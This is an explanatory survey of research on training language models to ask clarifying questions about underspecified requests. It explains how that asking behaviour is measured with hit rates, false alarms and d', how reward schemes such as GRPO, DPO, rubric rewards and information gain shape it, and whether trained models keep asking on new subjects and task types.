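# Do language models trained to ask clarifying questions still ask when the type of task changes?

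## What a clarifying question is, and what transfer means

A language model answers a person's typed request or, if its developers have connected it to tools such as a code editor or a booking system, carries it out. People leave things out of their requests all the time, and often this does no harm because any sensible reading leads to the same result. A request is underspecified when the right result depends on something the person left out or left open. A clarifying question is one the model asks the user to get that missing information before it answers or acts.

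Developers can train a model to ask such questions. They have mostly done so with question answering, or with short conversations in which another program plays the user. It is not obvious that a model which learned to ask there will also ask when somebody hands it a bug to fix. Here is one underspecified request from each of four settings:

- A factual question: "When did he land on the moon?" The example comes from Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022), in *CLAM*. The user means the astronaut Alan Bean and has not said so. What is missing is a name.
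- A coding request: "The date parser crashes on some inputs, please fix it." This one is invented, but it resembles the requests that Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, produced by having a language model shorten real bug reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The request omits the inputs that cause the crash, the error message, and what the parser ought to return instead.
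- A data question: "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" The user is looking at a company's tax table with one column for 2018 and one for 2019. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, take it from PACIFIC, a collection of conversations about company finances by Deng, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *PACIFIC*. The year is missing.
- An instruction to an agent, meaning a model that takes actions through tools: "Book me a flight to New York." This too is invented, after the query "Tell me how to reach New York" in a benchmark by Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *CLAMBER*. Their query lacks a starting point. The booking also lacks a date and a budget.

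These gaps differ in how easily they can be filled and in the consequences of a wrong guess. In the moon and tax questions, one or two words would fill the gap, and a wrong guess produces a wrong answer that the user may not notice. The bug report has several gaps, and a good programmer could fill some of them without asking, by feeding the parser odd dates until it crashes. If the model guesses wrong about the flight, it spends money on the wrong ticket.

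### Four steps

To benefit from a clarifying question, a model has to notice that information is missing, decide whether to ask for it, choose a question that will get it, and use the answer.

Here, "noticing" means that something in the model's output, such as a yes-or-no label or a probability, differs between underspecified and clear requests. Some gaps are visible in the wording, like the "he" in the moon question. Others are apparent only to someone who knows the subject. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out. The question seems to have one answer, but Wikipedia lists both a London premiere on 4 November 2001 and a cinema release on 16 November. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) calls the two kinds of gap "surface-detectable" and "knowledge-dependent". Knowledge-dependent gaps seem the likeliest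 for a model to miss on unfamiliar tasks, since a model that notices two release dates may not notice that a function's description never mentions time zones.

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes an unclear input to a clear task from a task that is itself unclear. If the task is to work out whose phone it is in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone", the task is clear but the sentence is ambiguous. The gaps in question answering are mostly of this kind. A bug report or an errand can leave the task itself unclear, and in long coding tasks, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues point out, several interdependent gaps may appear only as the work goes on.

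Deciding whether to ask is a separate step from noticing that information is missing, because a model can notice the gap and still not ask. When Kuhn and colleagues put a handful of labelled examples in the prompt, GPT-3 models could sort ambiguous trivia questions from clear ones. But when simply given questions to answer, language models rarely asked for clarification. The researchers suggest, without testing it, that this is because few dialogues in the training text contain clarifying questions. The decision also depends on how much a needless question bothers the user. In one of the researchers' scores, a correct answer to a clear question counts for 0.8 instead of 1 if the model first asked a needless question. They call the 0.8 arbitrary, and any fixed value probably would be, since the right penalty for interrupting a trivia question differs from the right penalty for checking before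 an agent buys a ticket. In coding, a model may also be able to look up the missing information instead of asking.

Li and colleagues use the tax table to show why the choice of question matters. A model that relied on prompting alone asked the user for more context, but the user only rephrased the original question, and the model answered 131,028. Their trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was the end of 2019, and correctly answered 73,260. Both models asked, so a measure that only counts questions would score them the same. Zhang and colleagues found that some of ChatGPT's failed questions were too vague to answer usefully, some requested information the user had already given, and some concerned the wrong aspect of the query. Questions about the wrong aspect made up about half of the failures where the query lacked a detail such as a person, place or time.

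The need to use the user's reply is easy to overlook in question answering, because the model adds the reply to the original question and answers again. A coding agent has to keep using the reply over dozens of actions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw one model get a file's location from the user and then search the code for the file anyway.

Other researchers divide the behaviour similarly. Deng and colleagues have a model predict the need for clarification, generate the question, and answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues study how models detect that need, ask, and use the interaction. Both schemes treat noticing the need and deciding whether to ask as one step, so they cannot identify a model that notices but doesn't ask.

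### Levels of transfer

Researchers use the word "transfer" for claims of very different strength. From the weakest to the most demanding:

- Recipe transfer. The researchers run the same training method again on data from the new task. Li and colleagues write in their abstract that their method "transfers across datasets without per-dataset tuning". Their description of the experiments makes clear what this means for AbgCoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages of text: they trained the model again on it. That is worth knowing, since a method might have worked on one dataset by luck. It leaves open what any single trained model carries with it.
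- The same weights on new subject matter. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. A model that learned to ask about company accounts now gets trivia questions. It is still answering questions, and the answers are still short.
- The same weights on a new type of task, such as writing code or analysing data. What counts as a gap changes, and so does what the model must do with the reply.
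- The same weights in a new form of interaction. A model that learned in chat now works through tools, with databases to search and actions that change something. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) reports a test of this sort, in which a trained questioner deals with simulated customers of a shop and an airline.

All the kinds of transfer on this list except recipe transfer are zero-shot, meaning that researchers test the trained weights on the new task without further training. Real tests usually change more than one thing at a time. For example, a coding agent faces both a new type of task and a new form of interaction, so if it stops asking questions, the test alone is not enough to tell which change caused it.

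In the shop-and-airline test, the researchers compared the trained questioner with the same model, prompted but without the training. Without that comparison, a good score on the new task might only mean that the original model was already good at it. They also tried two prompts. One kept the stopping rule from question answering, which was to stop once all the user's needs were resolved. The other replaced it with a rule for tool use, which was to stop once the model had found the records required for the next action. A result with a rewritten prompt can still count as zero-shot transfer as defined here, but a model that needs the rewrite has carried over less of what it learned than one that doesn't.

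### Measuring when a model asks

Two rates describe when a model asks. The hit rate is the share of underspecified requests on which it asks. The false-alarm rate is the share of clear requests on which it asks anyway. Balanced accuracy combines them:

balanced accuracy = (hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

A model that always asks has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 1, and a model that never asks has 0 for both, so each has a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

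Balanced accuracy still mixes two things, which signal detection theory, a framework familiar from the psychology of perception, pulls apart. Suppose that every request gives the model some amount of evidence that information is missing. Underspecified requests give more on average than clear ones, but the two distributions overlap. The model asks whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the two distributions, and the asking threshold is the point at which the model starts to ask. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains for human observers, people can move their threshold according to what hits and false alarms are worth to them, while the distance between the distributions stays where it is. If both distributions are normal curves of equal spread, the rates give the distance directly:

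d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a rate into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d' of 0 means the model cannot tell the two kinds of request apart.

Two hypothetical models can have the same discrimination, a d' of 1.5, but different thresholds for asking. Model A has a middling threshold, with z-values of 0.75 for its hit rate and −0.75 for its false-alarm rate. Model B has a higher threshold, so it asks less often, and its z-values are −0.5 and −2.

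| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 77.3% | 30.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 22.7% | 2.3% |
| d' | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 77.3% | 64.3% |
| Right decisions if 16% of requests are underspecified | 77.3% | 87.0% |
| Right decisions if 79% of requests are underspecified | 77.3% | 44.9% |

Model B has much lower balanced accuracy than Model A, although it separates the two kinds of request exactly as well. Lowering its threshold would close the gap, without the model having to learn anything more about requests.

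Two models can have nearly the same accuracy and still differ greatly in how often they act. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) report balanced accuracies of 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini on When2Call, which tests whether a model calls a tool when it should. One of them rarely calls the tool even when it should, and the other calls it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't. In that study, a hit is an action. If a hit were a question instead, the sensitivity measure d' would stay the same and the threshold measure, c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], would change sign. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies the same formulas to agents that should sometimes decline to act, and reports a d' between 1.27 and 1.44 for six open-weight models.

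If a trained model's hit rate drops sharply on a new task, the model may have lost the ability to tell underspecified requests from clear ones, or its threshold for asking may be too high for that task. The threshold is probably easier to fix. Dong and colleagues shifted it in several models by adding a vector to their internal activations, and found no significant change in how well the models told the two kinds of request apart.

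Because z is infinite at rates of 0 and 1, d' is undefined for a model that always asks. The value of c depends on the examples in the benchmark, so values from two benchmarks are not directly comparable, as Dong and colleagues stress.

The last two rows of the table show how the share of right decisions depends on the mix of clear and underspecified requests in the test set. It equals the share of underspecified requests times the hit rate, plus the share of clear requests times one minus the false-alarm rate. Li and colleagues count 16% of PACIFIC as ambiguous, and 79% of AmbigNQ, the dataset of search questions that Min and colleagues built. A model that always asks is therefore right on 79% of AmbigNQ and 16% of PACIFIC, while a model that never asks is right on 21% and 84%. Model B would drop from 87% on PACIFIC to 45% on AmbigNQ without any change in the model, which could be mistaken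 for a failure of transfer.

Even the reported shares can differ between papers. Min and colleagues found more than one answer for 47% of their training questions, 51% of the development set and 56% of the test set, well below the 79% that Li and colleagues report. Li and colleagues also list 19,244 training items where the original dataset has 10,036, so the two teams were evidently counting different things. The share in PACIFIC varies less. Clarifying turns make up 320 of the 1,982 turns (16%) in its development set and 13% of the whole dataset.

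Real models can do worse than chance at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. Li and colleagues prompted an untrained model to choose at each turn between asking and answering. On PACIFIC, it asked for clarification on about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones, which gives a d' of about −0.2.

Coverage is the share of tasks in which every missing point was resolved before the final answer. The measures above don't track whether the model asked about everything, so a model that asks for the date of the New York flight but never asks where the user is leaving from still scores a hit.

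### History: question answering first, 2020 to 2024

The early work grew out of question answering, and at first it did not involve asking the user anything. In 2020, Min and colleagues had crowdworkers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each of 14,042 real Google queries. Their models had to return all the answers, each with the question rewritten to fit it. Min and colleagues preferred this to clarifying questions, which they thought would prolong the user's search.

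In CLAM (2022), Kuhn and colleagues got models to ask clarifying questions through prompting, with no training. They wrote 200 pairs of trivia questions, each with an ambiguous and a precise version. A second language model stood in for the user and answered from the precise version. Most later studies also rely on such a simulated user. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) supplied 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a clarifying question that a language model drafted and people corrected where necessary.

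CLAMBER (2024) covered a wider range of gaps, with eight categories and about 12,000 queries, but all the queries were still things a person might type into a search box or a chat window. ChatGPT, the best model Zhang and colleagues tested, labelled queries as ambiguous or clear with an average accuracy of 54%. The smaller models tended to call nearly everything ambiguous. Newer models have long since replaced all of these, so the scores are only of historical interest. Li and colleagues still trained on the older AmbigNQ and PACIFIC datasets in 2026.

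## How models are trained to ask

In most of this training, developers repeatedly hide part of a full request, let the model ask or answer, have a simulated user reply to any question, score the result, and adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The methods differ mainly in the scoring, which largely determines what a model learns that could carry over to a new task.

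### The loop, step by step

In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) use a language model to make incomplete questions from ordinary question-answer pairs in mathematics and medicine. The model removes or blurs details on which the answer depends and lists them in a rubric. The researchers audited 50 items from AskBench, the benchmark they built the same way. The rubrics had 3.7 entries on average, and 45 of the 50 were judged complete. Some entries named details that were not strictly needed to determine the answer, so a model trained on such rubrics will sometimes learn to ask for things that don't matter.

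Other developers use requests that are unclear from the start, so they don't have to hide any details themselves. Li and colleagues, whose method is called CIGAsk, use datasets such as PACIFIC, in which the requests were already ambiguous and annotators had recorded what the user meant. In *COLLABLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) prompt a simulated user to begin with vague or incomplete requests.

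The model then responds to the incomplete request, and the training program has to detect whether the response is a question. CIGAsk's model puts questions inside a special tag. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) checks whether the text starts with "Clarifying Question:". AskBench uses a judge, a larger language model that also does the scoring.

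If the model asked, the simulated user replies. It holds the full request but has orders not to give it away. AskBench's user may answer only the question it was just asked. CIGAsk's user must stay under 20 words, may not mention any figures, and has to push back on a vague question by asking what exactly the model needs. These orders shape what the model learns, because a vague question gets it nothing. (How far such users resemble people is a separate problem.)

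After scoring comes the update. Several of the methods use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at the same request and the program compares them with each other. CIGAsk samples five attempts per request and AskBench eight. Each attempt i with reward r_i gets an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

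The update makes the words of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the words of those with a negative advantage less likely, with limits on how far a single step can move the model. If two of five attempts ask and earn 1, while the other three guess and earn 0, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. The advantage is then about +1.2 for each attempt that asks and about −0.8 for each that guesses.

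This comparison works only if the attempts differ. If a model asks 5% of the time, only about 23% of groups of five attempts will include a question. In the other groups, the model gets no signal that asking would have been better. A model that almost never asks is therefore hard to teach by reward alone, which is one reason to begin with examples.

### Imitating examples

The simplest signal is a set of model dialogues. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make each word of the example more probable, given the words before it. The quantity that it minimises is

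loss = −Σ log π(w_t | everything before w_t)

where π is the model's probability for the next word w_t. It requires good dialogues for the task in question and no reward.

Zhang, Knox and Choi gave GPT-4 a search question with its set of possible answers, and had it write a clarifying question that would separate those answers, plus the reply that each kind of user would give. The possible answers came from human annotators for half of the data and from repeated guesses by a language model for the other half, because the researchers suspected that what is ambiguous for a model often differs from what is ambiguous for a person.

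Imitation seems to be an unreliable way to teach models to ask clarifying questions. Li and colleagues trained a model on about 1,300 dialogues that included clarification. It gave better answers on PACIFIC but never asked a question there. Zhao and colleagues had more success with imitation alone, which raised coverage from 21% to 58% on AskMind, the part of AskBench with missing information. But their model also asked needless extra questions in 11% of dialogues, compared with 0.3% for the untrained model.

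### Preferences that wait for the reply

Developers commonly train chat models on human preferences. Annotators see a conversation and rank several possible next responses. Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect that this practice discourages clarifying questions, because a complete answer based on a guess looks better at that moment than a question does.

Their remedy is to let the conversation run one exchange further before anyone ranks. Take a question with k different correct answers, depending on what the user meant. Each answer y_i stands for one simulated user. When the model asks a clarifying question, user i replies in keeping with y_i, and the model gives a final answer ŷ_i. The clarifying question then gets the score

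score = (1/k) Σ EM(ŷ_i, y_i)

where EM is 1 if the two answers match exactly and 0 otherwise. A direct answer gets the same kind of score, except that the program compares one answer with all k users' wishes. Say that three users mean three different things. A direct answer can satisfy one of them and scores 1/3. A clarifying question that leads to the right answer for two of them scores 2/3 and wins. If the question has only one correct answer and the model knows it, asking and answering both score 1, and ties go to the direct answer. That is the only charge for asking.

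The result is a pair of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns the pair into a loss:

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one, π_ref the model before this stage of training, σ the logistic function, and β a constant. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to π_ref, by a larger factor than that of the rejected one.

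This method needs several known answers per request, each short enough for a program to check. Search questions already have such answers. For a vague bug report, somebody would have to write several complete versions of the report and a way to test the fix for each.

ACT, by Maximillian Chen and colleagues (2025), also uses preference pairs, but its pairs contrast actions, such as asking and answering at the same point in a conversation. Li and colleagues call ACT an offline method that cannot adapt as the model's behaviour changes, but Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *CLEAT* that it refreshes its pairs by simulating conversations with the current model. Refreshing the pairs matters because a question's usefulness depends on what the model can do with the reply, and that changes during training.

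### Rewards for the rest of the conversation

Wu and colleagues extend the same idea to longer conversations. Their multiturn-aware reward for a response m, given the conversation so far and the user's hidden goal g, is the average reward of the conversations that could follow:

MR(m) = E[ R(conversation so far + m + future turns | g) ]

To estimate it, they simulate three continuations of at most two further turns each. The reward for a whole conversation is

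R = S(final solution, reference solution) − min(λ × tokens, 1) + R_judge

S measures success at the task, for example whether the code passes its tests. The middle term penalizes the text that the user has to read and write. R_judge, between 0 and 1, is a language model's rating of how engaging the assistant was.

One of their examples shows how looking ahead changes a response's score. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words but leaves several choices open. One response writes code at once, converting everything to lower case and dropping common words without checking with the user. Another asks which word-splitter the user prefers and how to handle errors. If the responses are scored immediately on task success, both get zero, since the first contains wrong code and the second contains none. If the score takes the next two or three turns into account, the question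 scores far higher because it leads to correct code.

The rating term can reward questions directly, whether or not they improve the solution, because the prompt for Wu and colleagues' interactivity judge gives its top grade to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". The token penalty only weakly discourages this. In coding and mathematics, the penalty per token (λ) is 0.0005, so an extra question and reply of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) lowers the reward by 0.05, much less than one grade on the judge's three-point scale adds.

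*SpeakRL*, by Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), uses the reward R_format + R_clarify, which does not depend on the task's outcome. R_format rewards the model for placing its reasoning and clarifying question correctly between their tags. R_clarify is a language model's rating of the question on criteria such as relevance, clarity and specificity. This method requires no correct answers, but it does require dialogues in which someone has already marked where clarification is necessary.

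### AskBench's rubric, with a worked dialogue

Zhao and colleagues reward the model for each turn and use the rubric to set the size of the reward. The judge classifies the model's message as an answer or a question and, if it is a question, identifies which of the m rubric items it covers.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Before the last turn: gives an answer | −2.0 |
| Before the last turn: asks about nothing on the rubric | −0.8 |
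| Before the last turn: asks about some of the m items | 0.8 |
| Before the last turn: asks about all m items | 1.0 |
| Last turn: answers correctly | 1.0 |
| Last turn: answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last turn: still asks | −2.0 |

In one example, the original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain, and asks for the most likely diagnosis given his ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The shortened version reads: "A patient presents with chest pain. Based on the ECG, what is the diagnosis?" The rubric's four items are the patient's age, his history of diabetes and high blood pressure, the sudden onset of the pain, and the ECG details.

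In an invented dialogue limited to three turns, the model first asks about the patient's age and existing conditions. That covers two of four items, so it earns 0.8. It then asks when the pain began and what the ECG shows, which covers the other two and earns another 0.8. On the last turn it correctly diagnoses a heart attack and earns 1.0. The total is 2.6, an average of 0.87 per turn.

With a limit of two turns, the model could have earned 1.0 by asking about all four items at once and another 1.0 by answering. That is less in total but more per turn, so whether one long question or two short ones earns more reward depends on how the training program combines the turns. Guessing "heart attack" immediately loses 2.0, even though the guess is right. If the model asks whether the patient smokes, which a doctor might well want to know, it loses 0.8 because smoking is not on the list.

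The judge also applies the rubric less reliably than it grades the final answer. When three judge models scored the same 50 dialogues, they agreed on whether the final answer was right in 96% to 98% of cases, but their scores for earlier turns matched exactly in only 60% to 80%.

Training with a rubric requires someone or something to list every item missing from every request. The reward also doesn't teach the model when not to ask, because every request in this reinforcement learning has something missing and answering immediately is never right.

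### CIGAsk: paying for useful replies

Li and colleagues replace the rubric with a measurement. Counterfactual information gain compares how probable the correct answer y* looks with and without the user's reply:

IG = log P_ref(y* | conversation with the reply) − log P_ref(y* | conversation without it)

P_ref comes from a copy of the model that does not change during training. The program limits IG to the range −0.5 to 2.0 and multiplies it by 0.3.

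In the tax-table example from the previous section, suppose the frozen copy gives the correct figure a probability of 0.4 before the user's reply and 0.9 after the user names the period. These probabilities are invented. The gain is log(0.9/0.4), or about 0.81, and the reward is about 0.24. The vague request for more context leaves the probability at 0.4, so the reward is zero.

Freezing the copy stops the reward from drifting as the model learns. When Li and colleagues used the model being trained to do the measuring, its hit rate on PACIFIC fell from 87% to 23%. The measure also depends on sensible replies from the simulated user. When that user was a small 3-billion-parameter model, only one of the eight replies the researchers checked matched the user's hidden meaning, and the hit rate dropped to 46%.

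The method needs a correct answer whose probability indicates whether the model has understood the request. This works when the answer is a number in a table, but a bug can have many good fixes, so the probability of one particular 50-line fix would be a poor guide.

### Why the bonus implies a threshold of one third

Information gain says which questions are good, but says little about when to ask at all. For that, Li and colleagues add a bonus at the end of each attempt, based on whether annotators had labelled the request ambiguous:

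| | Model asks | Model does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +r | −r |
| Clear request | −r | 0 |

They set r to 0.3. The model never sees the label. Suppose that, from the wording, it can only tell that the request is ambiguous with probability p. Then the expected bonus is

- for asking: p·r + (1 − p)·(−r) = r(2p − 1)
- for not asking: p·(−r) + (1 − p)·0 = −p·r

Asking pays when r(2p − 1) > −p·r. Dividing by r gives 2p − 1 > −p, and so p > 1/3.

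Whatever the size of r, a bonus with this pattern favors asking when the model's estimated probability of ambiguity is above one third. If answering a clear request directly also earned +r, the threshold would be one half. The asymmetry that gives the bonus its name therefore encourages the model to ask more readily.

Other parts of the training change the threshold. The reward also includes a score for the final answer. If asking raises that score by g on ambiguous requests and doesn't change it on clear ones, the threshold becomes r/(3r + g), which is 21% when r is 0.3 and g is 0.5. GRPO raises the threshold. Within a group of attempts, the bonus for asking differs from the bonus for not asking by 2r if the request is ambiguous and by r if it is clear, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which evens this out. If the attempts differed only in the bonus, and the same share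 of them asked in both kinds of group, the threshold would go back up to one half.

The trained model asked even more readily than this arithmetic suggests. On PACIFIC, it asked a clarifying question for 87.3% of ambiguous requests and 26.0% of clear ones. These rates fit a threshold of about 11%, assuming that 16% of requests are ambiguous and that the model's evidence of ambiguity is normally distributed with equal variance for both kinds of request. The one-third threshold therefore reflects the bonus alone and poorly predicts the result of the whole training run.

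The reward still has a strong effect on when the model asks. Li and colleagues removed each part in turn and trained each version only once, so small differences may be noise. The last two columns are calculated from their rates using the formulas in the previous section. A model with a higher c asks less readily.

| Rewards besides the answer score | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
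| Information gain and bonus | 87.3% | 26.0% | 1.78 | −0.25 |
| Bonus only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 1.68 | 0.13 |
| Information gain only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.85 | 1.37 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.45 | 1.59 |

Most of the change comes from the bonus, which lowers the asking threshold and greatly improves discrimination. Information gain alone does little to increase how often the model asks, probably because the program rescales the gains within each group to average zero. This ranks questions against each other but does not favour asking over answering.

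Another limitation is that the bonus has no effect on the update when the model asks no question in any of its five attempts at an ambiguous request, because each attempt's reward and the group mean both fall by 0.3.

### Informative questions that don't help

Huang and colleagues object to judging a question by how much information it yields. In their example, an agent must choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would tell the agent something about the user but wouldn't help it choose, while asking when the user has to be there may settle the choice.

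They also give a numerical example. The user's hidden goal has two independent parts: X, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and W, which is a whole number from 1 to K. The agent gets a reward of 1 for predicting X correctly and nothing for predicting W. With K = 8, learning W provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, while learning X provides 1 bit. But learning W doesn't increase the agent's expected reward, because it still predicts X correctly only half the time. After learning X, it always predicts X correctly.

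CIGAsk largely avoids this problem because it measures how much a reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and a reply about airlines would leave that probability unchanged. But it measures the gain for the frozen copy, and the model being trained may use the reply better or worse. In Huang and colleagues' example, an agent that ignores the reply gains nothing even from learning X.

CLEAT therefore measures the effect on the agent itself. The residual query value of asking about an item z, at a point h in the conversation, for the current model π, is

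g_π(h, z) = Q_π(h, z) − V_π(h)

Q is the expected result if the agent asks about item z and then carries on, and V is the expected result if it carries on without being made to ask. In the second case the agent may still choose to ask something, so g is what the extra question adds. The training program estimates g by replaying the task from the same point with the same hidden goal, several times with the extra question and several times without it, and taking the difference between the average results. A small separate model, the controller, learns to predict g. When the system is in use, the controller has the agent ask about the item with the highest predicted g, if that g is above zero.

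Developers can use this signal without ambiguity labels or a correct wording for the question, but they must be able to rewind the task and run it again, which is easy in a simulation and usually impossible with a live customer. Zero is the right cut-off only if the task's score includes a penalty for taking up the user's time. Huang and colleagues apply no penalty for questions when a benchmark doesn't set one.

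Their evidence that decision value beats information gain in practice is modest. They used each to choose which questions to try out during training. Compared with using neither, information gain helped in four of six settings and hurt in two, by 3.3 points on airline tasks and 2.0 on telecom. Decision value did better than information gain in all six. Each figure averages three runs, and runs of the full method varied by about two points on the same two tasks, so the consistency across settings is stronger evidence than any one difference.

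### What might carry over

Models trained with these signals may behave differently from one another on a new type of task. This is a guess based on how the rewards work, and only tests on new tasks can confirm it.

AskBench's penalty for early answers, Wu and colleagues' interactivity rating and SpeakRL's reward for well-formed questions should all produce a general habit of asking. This habit has a good chance of carrying over to new types of task because it depends so little on the content of the request. But a model trained only on incomplete requests hasn't learned to answer complete ones without asking, so it could often ask unnecessary questions about clear bug reports or database queries.

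CIGAsk's bonus should teach a model how much evidence of ambiguity it needs before asking, and that threshold will probably fit the mix of requests in training. The evidence needed to reach a one-in-three chance that a request is ambiguous differs between datasets. In PACIFIC, where 16% of requests are ambiguous, the wording has to be about 2.6 times as likely in an ambiguous request as in a clear one. In AmbigNQ, where 79% are ambiguous, wording that is seven times as likely in a clear request is enough. An ideal learner with a d' of 1.5 and only the bonus to guide it would learn to ask on 54% of ambiguous and 8% of clear requests with PACIFIC's mix, and on 98% and 72% with AmbigNQ's. If it learned on PACIFIC and then moved to work where most requests leave something out, it would ask far too little, even though it could spot gaps as well as before.

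The rubrics and the information gain also teach a model which details tend to be missing, such as a patient's age, a unit of measurement, or the year in a financial table. Of the things they teach, this seems the least likely to transfer to a new type of task. A model that has learned to ask "Which year?" may detect that a bug report is incomplete but not ask for the error message. Its hit rate would look good even though its coverage was poor. CLEAT partly avoids this problem because a fixed component lists the items it can ask about for each task, using the task's own data fields where they exist. That list could change for a new task without retraining, but the controller's estimates of how useful each item is would still come from the old tasks.

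## From one kind of question answering to another

The easiest change for a trained model is a new subject or a new kind of missing information, with the question-and-answer format unchanged. If the model stopped asking clarifying questions here, it would be unlikely to ask them in coding or in long tasks with tools.

### Search in an unfamiliar subject

A conversational search system must choose on every turn whether to show the documents it has found or first ask the user a question. In *STYLE*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a system to make this choice in three subject areas and tested it in a fourth without further training. They held out each of four datasets in turn: web searches, customers' questions about financial services, support for Microsoft products, and books and films. Between 50% and 60% of the queries in each dataset are ambiguous.

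The paper first examines why earlier methods did poorly on unfamiliar subjects. Those methods, which add instructions or examples to the prompt of a general language model, each tended to behave the same way whatever the subject. The CLAM prompts of 2022 asked with about the same probability on every turn. ProCoT, which has the model reason step by step about whether the query is ambiguous, asked more often as the conversation went on. A small classifier trained on the subject in question found more of the wanted documents than these methods did, and its pattern of asking differed from one subject to the next. How much a question helps also varies by subject. In the Microsoft data, asking typically pushed the wanted document about 20 places down the ranking, so a good system should hardly ask there at all.

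STYLE leaves the language model's weights unchanged and adds a planner, a two-layer neural network. The planner takes as input encodings of the conversation and the retrieved documents, along with the scores the search used to rank those documents. If its output reaches 0.5, the system asks a clarifying question, which the language model writes. Chen and colleagues trained the planner by reinforcement learning against a simulated user, using a random selection of the training subjects in each round.

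The table gives the share of searches on a subject new to the planner in which the system found the wanted document within five turns.

| Unseen subject | Search that never asks | ProCoT | STYLE, trained on one other subject | STYLE, trained on three | Trained on three, without ranking scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web searches | 70.6% | 75.6% | 82.9% | 86.6% | 76.5% |
| Financial services | 62.0% | 65.8% | 71.3% | 71.7% | 64.3% |
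| Microsoft products | 63.8% | 62.3% | 64.1% | 65.1% | 64.8% |
| Books and films | 63.4% | 64.5% | 68.0% | 70.0% | 64.1% |

STYLE beats ProCoT by 6.3 percentage points on average, which is roughly the 10% that Chen and colleagues claim if measured relative to ProCoT's score. They credit part of this gain to the variety of the training subjects, but the evidence for that is weaker than they suggest. Training on a single other subject already produces 4.5 of the 6.3 points, and training on two did slightly worse on average than training on one.

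The ranking scores matter far more. Without them, the average falls to within half a point of ProCoT's. A ranking score shows how well the search went, and it means much the same thing for a film as for a software fault. That is probably why a planner that relies on it still works when the subject changes.

This is zero-shot transfer by a small planner, not by a language model that has learned to ask. Chen and colleagues scored the planner by search success, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate on the new subjects are unknown. A model that answers from memory has no ranking scores to rely on.

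### From company accounts to trivia

Li and colleagues trained the language model itself, the 7-billion-parameter CIGAsk, on PACIFIC's questions about company accounts. They then gave it 500 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 500 real Google queries from NQ Open, with no table or passage to consult. It asked a clarifying question on 5.6% of the trivia questions and 9.4% of the Google queries.

In a separate run, the trained model had to answer directly. Its scores for word overlap with the correct answer were 56.2 on TriviaQA and 25.9 on NQ Open, compared with 54.0 and 25.1 before training. So the training did not damage the model's knowledge or make it ask too many questions.

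That is evidence of restraint but little evidence that the model can detect ambiguity, because neither test had labels for which questions were ambiguous. Li and colleagues also do not report how often the untrained model asked for clarification on these questions, so some of the restraint may predate the training.

The model seems to have asked too rarely on NQ Open. The dataset's questions come from the same collection of Google queries as AmbigNQ, and Min and colleagues found more than one answer for about half of the queries they annotated. If half of the 500 test questions were ambiguous, the model's hit rate was at most 19%, compared with 87% on PACIFIC. It would reach 19% only if it never asked about a clear question. It also asked less often on both new datasets than on PACIFIC's clear questions, where it asked 26% of the time.

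At least two explanations are possible. The model may have kept an asking threshold that suits PACIFIC, where only 16% of questions are ambiguous. Or it may have failed to detect the gaps, since a financial table can show the competing answers side by side, while knowledge-dependent gaps like the Harry Potter one don't appear in the text. Testing the PACIFIC-trained weights on AmbigNQ, which has ambiguity labels, would have helped separate these explanations, but Li and colleagues retrained the model on that dataset instead.

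The paper quotes three of the model's questions. When asked "who won oscar for best director this month", the model asked for the year. When a question about a television series named the season but not the episode, it asked for the episode. Both details were missing, although a model would also learn to ask "Which year?" from company accounts. The third question asks whether the user means the gangster who was due for release from Alcatraz in November 1939, which seems to repeat the original question.

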